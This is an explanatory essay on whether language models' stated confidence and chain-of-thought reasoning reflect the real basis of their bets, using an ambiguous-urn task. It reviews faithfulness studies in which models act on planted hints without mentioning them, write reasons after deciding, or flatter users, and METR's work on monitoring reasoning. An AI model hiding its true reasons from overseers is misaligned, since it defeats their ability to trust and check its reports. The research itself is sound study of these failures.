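A raised threshold makes a model bet less often than its probability would justify. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found a stranger pattern, in which models bet against the outcome their own probabilities favored.

The first test used a fair coin. Each model had $100 and could buy either side of a market that priced heads at 0.25 or 0.75. At 0.25, a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs $0.25 and is worth $0.50 on average, so someone who maximizes expected money should spend the full $100 on heads. Five of the seven models did this, and spent the full $100 on tails when heads was priced at 0.75. Six always picked the better side, including when the prompt described a logarithmic utility, for which smaller bets are optimal.

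The same models did much worse on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers first measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, then showed it the market's probability and asked for a bet. They stressed in the prompt that the bet should follow the model's beliefs. No model picked the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models picked the wrong side in most cases. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero.

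Bets on the wrong side can't easily be explained by a model reasonably revising its probability after seeing the market price, which is new information. If the model's stated probability is 0.7 and the market price is 0.4, the price should move the model's probability towards 0.4, but "yes" is still the better bet as long as that probability stays above 0.4.

Another possibility is that models don't adopt the utility function in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second paper by Yamin and others, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A more cautious utility function would make the bets smaller but wouldn't reverse them.

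Random choice doesn't explain the bets well either, because the direction of each model's bets was about 90% correlated across the two utility functions. The models apparently bet on some stable basis that their stated confidence didn't capture. Some of the mismatches may be trivial, since a model that says 0.41 when the price is 0.40 would switch sides after a slight change in its estimate. But under logarithmic utility the best bet in such near-ties is very small, so they are unlikely to explain why the models did worse than not betting.

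Two further experiments found a weaker mismatch. When models could look up the answer to a trivia question, they tended to do so more often when their confidence was low, but for some models the relationship was close to zero. When a user told them that an answer was wrong, they were only moderately more likely to defend it if they had been confident in it. Models with better calibrated probabilities were barely more consistent overall. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, but this figure is very rough because it is based on only seven models.

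The probability for the unknown urn is 0.5, which is as easy to work out as the coin's. A model that bets sensibly when told the probability is 0.5 has therefore shown most of the skill the urn requires, and if it then refuses the unknown urn, poor arithmetic is an unlikely reason. As with the urn, the prompts for the forecasts don't give the model a probability. But the forecasts are much harder, and Pal and colleagues didn't offer a lottery with matching odds as Heath and Tversky did, so the contrast between coins and forecasts could be due to difficulty as easily as to ambiguity. Current models may also behave differently from the older ones in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models of 2026 are more consistent.

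### Choices that change while the probability doesn't

An experimenter can also try to change the choice without changing the belief. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The models weren't told whether the stock was good or bad, but saw a payoff after each of six choices.

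If the stock is good with probability *p*, its average payoff in dollars is

5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5.

This is more than $3 only if *p* is above 0.8. A model that assigns equal probability to good and bad should therefore choose the bond, unless it is risk-seeking.

Before each choice, the models saw an image, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what it brought to mind. They were told the image had nothing to do with the investment. Even so, moving from negative to positive images raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points. The stated probability that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct Bayesian answer. The models would have earned significantly more by following their own stated probabilities.

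The disagreement is more striking because all six rounds took place in one conversation, so each model could see its earlier probabilities when it made later choices. The effect was smaller in the GPT-5 models and larger when a model was less confident.

In the main experiment, the model made its choice right after the image but gave its probability later, after seeing the stock's latest payoff. When Zheng moved the probability question to just after the image, the images significantly affected both answers. Zheng interprets this as evidence that the image brings related memories into the context. The result also means an image may influence whichever answer comes next, so the main experiment makes the probability and the choice look more separate than they are.

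The stock resembles an unknown urn that has either 25% or 75% winning balls. An irrelevant image or a cheerful sentence in the prompt might therefore change how often a model bets on such an urn while it still states 0.5. However, the bond is a sure payment, unlike the alternative in an urn test. Positive images could just have made the models more willing to take risks, which should not affect a matching probability.

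Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o mini on positive or negative text. The copy trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on negative news. The gap was smaller for restaurant reviews, at 51% for positive reviews and 42% for negative ones. A model's reluctance to bet on an urn could likewise come partly from the tone of its training text rather than from an attitude to unknown odds.

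### Changing a model's confidence directly

The evidence so far for a link between probabilities and choices is correlational. A stated probability might predict a decision because both reflect a third factor, such as how familiar the topic is. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried to change a model's confidence and see whether its decisions changed too.

Four models first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and researchers measured their confidence in each answer. The models then saw the same questions with an added option to abstain. Their confidence in the first round predicted whether they abstained in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the other factors the researchers considered, such as the subject of the question. The confidence that models stated in writing predicted abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

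For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could edit. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model was confident, did the same for 25 on which it was not, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing confidence. Shifting the activations along this direction while the model answered made it abstain less, and shifting them the opposite way made it abstain more. A statistical analysis attributed most of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and less to a change in the confidence threshold below which it abstains.

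This is better evidence than a correlation, but part of the result is built into the method. The researchers ranked the questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the option to abstain. A direction derived from that ranking already contains the tendency to abstain, so it isn't surprising that adding it changes how often the model abstains.

In a final phase, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level, and they used their confidence to do so. They seem to be worse at working out the right level from the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, even though their stated confidence would have helped them decide when to abstain. Both findings can be true if a model's confidence affects whether it abstains but its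 threshold changes too little with the size of the penalty.

All of these measurements concern a model's confidence in its own answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that this reported confidence reflects the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. P(red) is the chance of a draw, so the model has no answer of its own to commit to. P(win) is more likely to reflect commitment if the experimenter asks for it after the model has picked a bet, which is another reason to assign the bet in the prompt.

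An experimenter could adapt the method to the urn task in an open-weight model. They would record activations for known urns with many and with few winning balls, use the difference as a direction for probability, and add that direction to the activations only where the prompt describes the unknown urn. If P(red) and the share of bets on that urn both rise, a common representation probably influences both. If P(red) rises from 0.5 to 0.6 but the bets stay the same, the stated probability does not reliably indicate what makes the model avoid the urn.

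## Stated suspicion and chain of thought as evidence of the reason

A model may avoid the unknown urn on both colours and explain its choice by writing "it may be rigged". If that is its real reason, its bets reflect suspicion and are not evidence of ambiguity aversion. But people often raise the possibility of cheating when they discuss Ellsberg's urns, so a model could write the sentence without expecting anyone to cheat. An experimenter can compare the stated reason with the model's other answers, then remove the opportunity for cheating and see whether the choice changes.

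### Checking a stated suspicion

For the model whose matching probability is 0.42 for both colours, suspicion explains all of the avoidance only if the model, in a fresh conversation, puts its chance of winning at about 0.42. If it says 0.48, suspicion explains only 0.02 of the 0.08 shortfall from an even chance. If it says 0.5, either that number or its written reason is an inaccurate report of the basis for its bet.

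The experimenter can also ask how likely the model thinks cheating is. Call that probability *s*. If a cheat would remove every winning ball, a P(win) of 0.42 requires an *s* of 16%, as in the earlier example. A more careful cheat might leave 15 winning balls among the 50. In that case

P(win) = 0.5 × (1 − *s*) + 0.3 × *s* = 0.5 − 0.2*s*,

and 0.42 requires an *s* of 40%. The question therefore has to cover what the cheat would do as well as how likely cheating is.

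The reported suspicion may also be too weak to explain the choice, for example if a model puts the chance of cheating at 5% but still takes a known urn with 23 winning balls.

A model that imitates a suspicious person well could pass all these checks, so the experimenter also needs to change the situation. One option is to let the model pick the winning colour after someone has sealed the urn, as Jabarian and Lazarus did with people. This may not separate suspicion from ambiguity aversion. A suspicious model might expect a cheat to have predicted its pick, especially if models usually say red. An ambiguity-averse model might pick at random, which gives it a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the urn holds and so removes the ambiguity as well as the opportunity to cheat.

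A cleaner test has a machine seal the urn before a coin toss decides which colour pays, as suggested earlier. The machine has to set the number of red balls by an undisclosed rule so that the mix stays unknown. The toss has to come before the model chooses, because a later toss would remove the ambiguity in the same way as a random pick.

For the same reason, the prompt shouldn't just say that someone filled the urn at random. A model may take this to mean a fair coin toss for each ball, which makes the chance of red a known 0.5. That version is still useful as a separate test, because a model that avoids even this urn is probably repeating the textbook story or following a habit.

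| Test | Real suspicion | Ambiguity aversion | Textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(win) in the original prompt | About 0.42 | 0.5, or the worst case from a maxmin chooser | 0.5 |
| Model picks the colour after sealing | Avoidance stops, unless the model expects the cheat to guess its pick | Avoidance continues, unless the model picks at random | Avoidance continues |
| Machine with an undisclosed rule, then a coin toss for the colour | Avoidance stops | Avoidance continues | Avoidance continues |
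| Fair coin toss for each ball | Avoidance stops | Avoidance stops | Avoidance continues if the prompt still resembles the story |

These predictions depend on the model treating the prompt as true. Daniel Chen's objection to the urn filled through a field of nails applies here, because a sentence that rules out cheating may raise the possibility of it. The experimenter can avoid words such as "rigged" and "fair", and say that the same machine filled both urns.

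The size of the change indicates how much of the avoidance suspicion explains. With the curve from the earlier example, the model takes a known urn with 23 winning balls 73% of the time. If suspicion were the whole explanation, removing it would move the crossing from 21 balls to 25 and lower that share to 27%. With 100 answers to each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a fall of 46 points would be easy to detect. A fall to 50% would mean that suspicion explained about half of the avoidance.

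The share might also stay at 73% while the model stops writing about cheating and starts writing that it prefers "known odds". This would show that suspicion wasn't necessary for the model to avoid the urn, but it wouldn't make the new stated reason any more trustworthy than the old one.

### How researchers test written reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning, before answering. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the factors that produced the answer. If experimenters could trust it to be faithful, they could read the reason for a bet there instead of running these tests.

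Nobody can directly observe the factors that influence a model's answer, so researchers add one to the prompt. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the cue probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the cue.

An early version of this test is Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, and the feature changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Those models are now dated, but Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According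 to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), faithfulness rates were as low as 25% for some types of hint.

Young's own study covered 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six types of misleading hint. It examined 10,506 responses in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched the thinking and the visible answer in each response separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor".

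| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with hint words only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers mentioned the hint.

The exact figures are uncertain, partly because Young counted every response that matched the hint's wrong answer, including those in which the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. Some of the search words, such as "pattern" and "source", can easily appear in reasoning that ignores the hint, and such chance matches are more likely in the thinking because it is usually much longer than the answer. The results also depend on the method of measurement. When Young used a language model as the judge in an earlier study, the professor's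 hint had the lowest faithfulness rate of the six, at 53.9%, but in the word search it was the hint that models acknowledged most openly.

Guessing can also make a model look unfaithful. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without any clues. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second run had included a clue, the model could have appeared to use it on those 16 questions and hide that it had done so.

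Newer models also often ignore planted clues. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 used them much less than earlier models did, which made Anthropic's tests less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* is more favourable to the method, as its title indicates.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning leaves out a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test is too strict, because it assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out as a series of steps. If it can't, a model might leave out the hint without giving a false account. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) focuses more on misplaced trust, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models. On either view, an experimenter using the urn can't conclude that a model has no suspicion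 just because its reasoning doesn't mention any.

The cue test is easy to adapt. The experimenter adds the sentence "The person who filled the urn pays the prize" and counts how often the model mentions cheating. Suppose the sentence raises the share of runs in which the model refuses the unknown urn and takes the known one from 27% to 73%. If the cue never makes the model more willing to bet on the unknown urn, about 27 of every 73 refusals with the cue would have happened without it. The cue caused the other 46, or 63%, so faithful reasoning needs to mention it in only about 63% of refusals. A rate of 10% would be a clear sign of unfaithfulness, but a rate of 60% would not.

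### Silence, late reasons and an unused 0.5

A model may base its bet on a suspicion that it never writes down. In Young's study, a reader who saw only the visible answers would have missed most of the acknowledgments, so an urn experiment should save the thinking wherever the developer makes it available. Some influences don't appear in the thinking either. Models also don't mention cues that leave their answers unchanged. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases. A model could likewise consider the possibility of cheating, dismiss it and write nothing about it.

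The opposite error is to accept a suspicion as the reason for a choice when the model added it after choosing. If the prompt asks for a choice and then a reason, a model that answers directly writes its choice before it starts on the reason. Asking for the reason first only partly helps. Young cites Boppana and others (2026), who used measurements of models' internal activations to show that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

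A suspicion stated early in the reasoning may also have no effect on the model's choice. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave reasoning models questions that lacked information needed for an answer. Most of the models wrote very early that the question might be unsolvable, but they kept reasoning and seldom declined to answer. Similarly, a model that writes "it may be rigged" near the start of its reasoning could choose the known urn for another reason.

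A probability in the reasoning raises the same problem. Suppose a model writes that red and black each have a probability of 0.5, then picks the known urn with 23 winning balls. The model may never have used the 0.5, although it appears to have started from that number and refused the other bet anyway. An experimenter who can edit the reasoning can change 0.5 to 0.6 and let the model continue from there. If the model still picks the known urn just as often, the number probably had little effect on its choice.

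This borrows from Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut short, corrupted and paraphrased models' reasoning. As Young describes the results, models could still reach correct answers after such changes, which suggests they may write some reasoning to justify an answer they would have given anyway. An edited urn prompt needs a further check, because the model may notice that 0.6 doesn't follow from the description and correct it. Its choice would then not be evidence of the edited number's effect.

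### Reasoning that changes the answer

Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it poorly explains why the model gave that answer. Smolin and Wilder measured such an effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each of their three domains.

For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without being asked for a number. The researchers then replayed each piece five times and asked for a probability. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities for each model in each domain. If the reasoning had no effect, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than other answers about the same case.

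They were considerably more alike. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder used the intraclass correlation, which here is

variance between pieces of reasoning / (variance between pieces + variance within them).

Typically, about half the variation in the reported probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning the model had written. The other half arose after that reasoning was written and may partly reflect further reasoning, because the probability question also asked the model to explain itself before answering.

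Suppose that for one urn, 40% of the pieces of reasoning mention cheating and lead to an average P(win) of 0.42, while the rest lead to an average of 0.50. The variance between pieces is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.08², or about 0.0015. If answers that follow the same piece have a standard deviation of 0.04, the variance within pieces is 0.0016, and the intraclass correlation is again about 0.5.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 of their questions about probabilities and decisions after each one. Probabilities a model stated after the same reasoning usually predicted its decisions better, and sometimes much better, than probabilities it stated after different reasoning about the same case. This suggests that the reasoning changed judgments and decisions together.

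The design also lets the probability and the bet follow from the same reasoning, whereas in separate conversations they come from different trains of thought. An experimenter can save one piece of reasoning about the urn, ask for P(win) in one continuation, and offer the bet in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. The saved reasoning should end before the model names a probability or an urn, because otherwise the model may just repeat what it has written.

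Smolin and Wilder's result is good evidence that the text influences the answer, because the continuations of a case differ only in that text. It doesn't show which part of the text matters. A piece that includes "it may be rigged" might lower P(win) because of that sentence, or because it also includes several statements that nobody knows the mix. To find out, the experimenter can delete the sentence about cheating and replay the rest.

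Suppose deleting the sentence about cheating reduces the share of known-urn choices from 73% to 50%. The sentence then influences the choice in the runs where it appears, but it doesn't explain why the model avoids the ambiguous urn in runs where it never mentions cheating. If the model avoids that urn in every run, the intraclass correlation for its bets is undefined because the bets don't vary. The cause of the avoidance could be something all the runs share, such as the model's training or the wording of the prompt.

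### Reasons that do not match choices

*Sparks of Rationality* prints some examples in which a model's answer contradicts its reasoning. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered B, the $30. A model could likewise conclude that it is indifferent between the urns and then pick the known one, and its choice would look like ambiguity aversion.

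In another example, the cause is much better known because the researchers added a vector associated with fear to Qwen3-8B's activations while it chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Without the vector, the output calmly discussed interest rates. With it, the output described the model as shaking and attributed its panic to the user's way of writing rather than to the change in its activations.

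In a third example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and an option with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Told to act as if it were afraid, it calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average. It still chose to save one life, on the grounds that a frightened person would avoid uncertainty, even though the second option always saves at least three. Told to act angry, it made the same calculation and chose the second option. The calculation's presence in the reasoning therefore doesn't by itself show that it determined the choice.

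The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such mismatches are. The best evidence on their frequency comes from Freedman and Toni (2026). In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, they had four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. The model picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

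Freedman and Toni used many of these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

log odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄,

where each *d* is the difference between A and B on one attribute. On new problems, this formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute that most favoured the predicted option was the one the model named in only 61.0% of cases.

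This comparison somewhat understates how well the models explained themselves. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its most important attribute favours that option, so it can't match an attribute the model names in favour of its own choice. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those would be 61.0/80.4, or about 76%. That still leaves a mismatch in about a quarter of them, though some of these may be errors in the formula, which only estimates what drove the choice.

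The stated reasons were far from random. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models named it in at most 0.3% of responses. Reasoning before the answer improved agreement on the main attribute for three of the four model families in all three settings, but reduced it for Ministral. Overall agreement was almost the same, at 61.3%, when Freedman and Toni asked the models in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was.

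An urn experiment could use the same method. The prompts would vary whether the person who filled the unknown urn knew the winning colour, how wide a range of mixes was possible, and how many winning balls the known urn held. If the filler's knowledge hardly changes the model's choices but the model names cheating as its main reason in 80% of refusals, the stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused. The effect of the range is easiest to interpret when the filler doesn't know the winning colour. If the filler does know, a narrow range also limits how much cheating could reduce the chance of winning, so a suspicious model would respond to the range too.

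Asking the model to review its own reasoning is an easier alternative. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which studied ordinary prompts without planted cues, models reread their own solutions in a separate conversation and looked for clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step. The paper interprets this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so it distinguished the two groups poorly. If a model reviews its own urn answer and confirms that it had been suspicious, that confirmation is a second stated reason and needs the same checks as the first.

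### Does the urn require written reasoning?

METR accepts that chains of thought leave things out but argues that they can still be informative. When a model can't do a task without writing its reasoning down, the important steps have to appear in the text, although a reader may not understand them.

To test this, METR's researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, and others required several steps to decipher. The researchers measured how well each model could use each clue when it had to answer immediately. They then collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. The models plausibly omitted both their steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these runs.

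A second test used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether a model had used a clue, given the problem and the model's reasoning but not the clue itself. It flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. Detection stayed at about 99% for the simplest clues, even though models often didn't disclose using them.

The urn choice is more like METR's simple clues than its complex ones, because a model needs no calculation to prefer an option labelled "50/50" to one labelled "ratio unspecified". METR warns that simple behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, may leave no sign in the reasoning.

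The detector's success with simple clues is unlikely to carry over to the urn. The maths problems were too hard for the models to solve without the clues, so a correct answer without a proper solution was suspicious. A short argument for the known urn provides no similar evidence of the model's reason, because a suspicious model, an ambiguity-averse model and a model repeating a textbook could all write it. METR also instructed the models to use the clues and discarded clues that a model ignored too often. The researchers therefore knew what the detector was supposed to find, but nobody knows in advance the real reason for a model's answer to an ordinary urn prompt.

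An experimenter can measure how much the choice depends on written reasoning by asking the model for the urn's letter immediately and comparing its choices with those it makes after reasoning. If the model takes a known urn with 23 winning balls 73% of the time either way, it probably doesn't need the written reasoning to avoid the unknown urn, so that reasoning is weak evidence of why it does.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern when models evaluated sources of information. With reasoning on or off, four models responded to a source in almost the same way whether its statistics were valid or impossible. The paper concludes that the weakness was present before the reasoning began and that the reasoning didn't correct it. A tendency to avoid unknown odds could also be present before reasoning begins and remain uncorrected by it.

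If the share rises from 50% without reasoning to 73% with it, the reasoning contributes to the choice, and deleting or editing its sentences becomes more worthwhile.

The experimenter could also make suspicion depend on a harder problem. The prompt might include a log of a dozen events, such as who had the key to the room, when someone sealed the urn and who heard the winning colour announced. In one version, the events together imply that the person who filled the urn could have known the winning colour. In the other, one event happens at a different time, which makes this impossible. The experimenter first confirms that the model can't tell the versions apart when it has to answer immediately, but can after reasoning.

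If the model then avoids the urn more often in the version that allows cheating, METR's results suggest that its reasoning will show how it worked out that cheating was possible. If it avoids the urn equally often in both versions, this particular opportunity to cheat is probably not the cause, even if the model writes "it may be rigged" both times. The cause could still be a vague distrust of any urn with hidden contents or a simple dislike of unknown odds, since neither requires the log. The test can therefore make a specific suspicion visible in the reasoning, but not ambiguity aversion.
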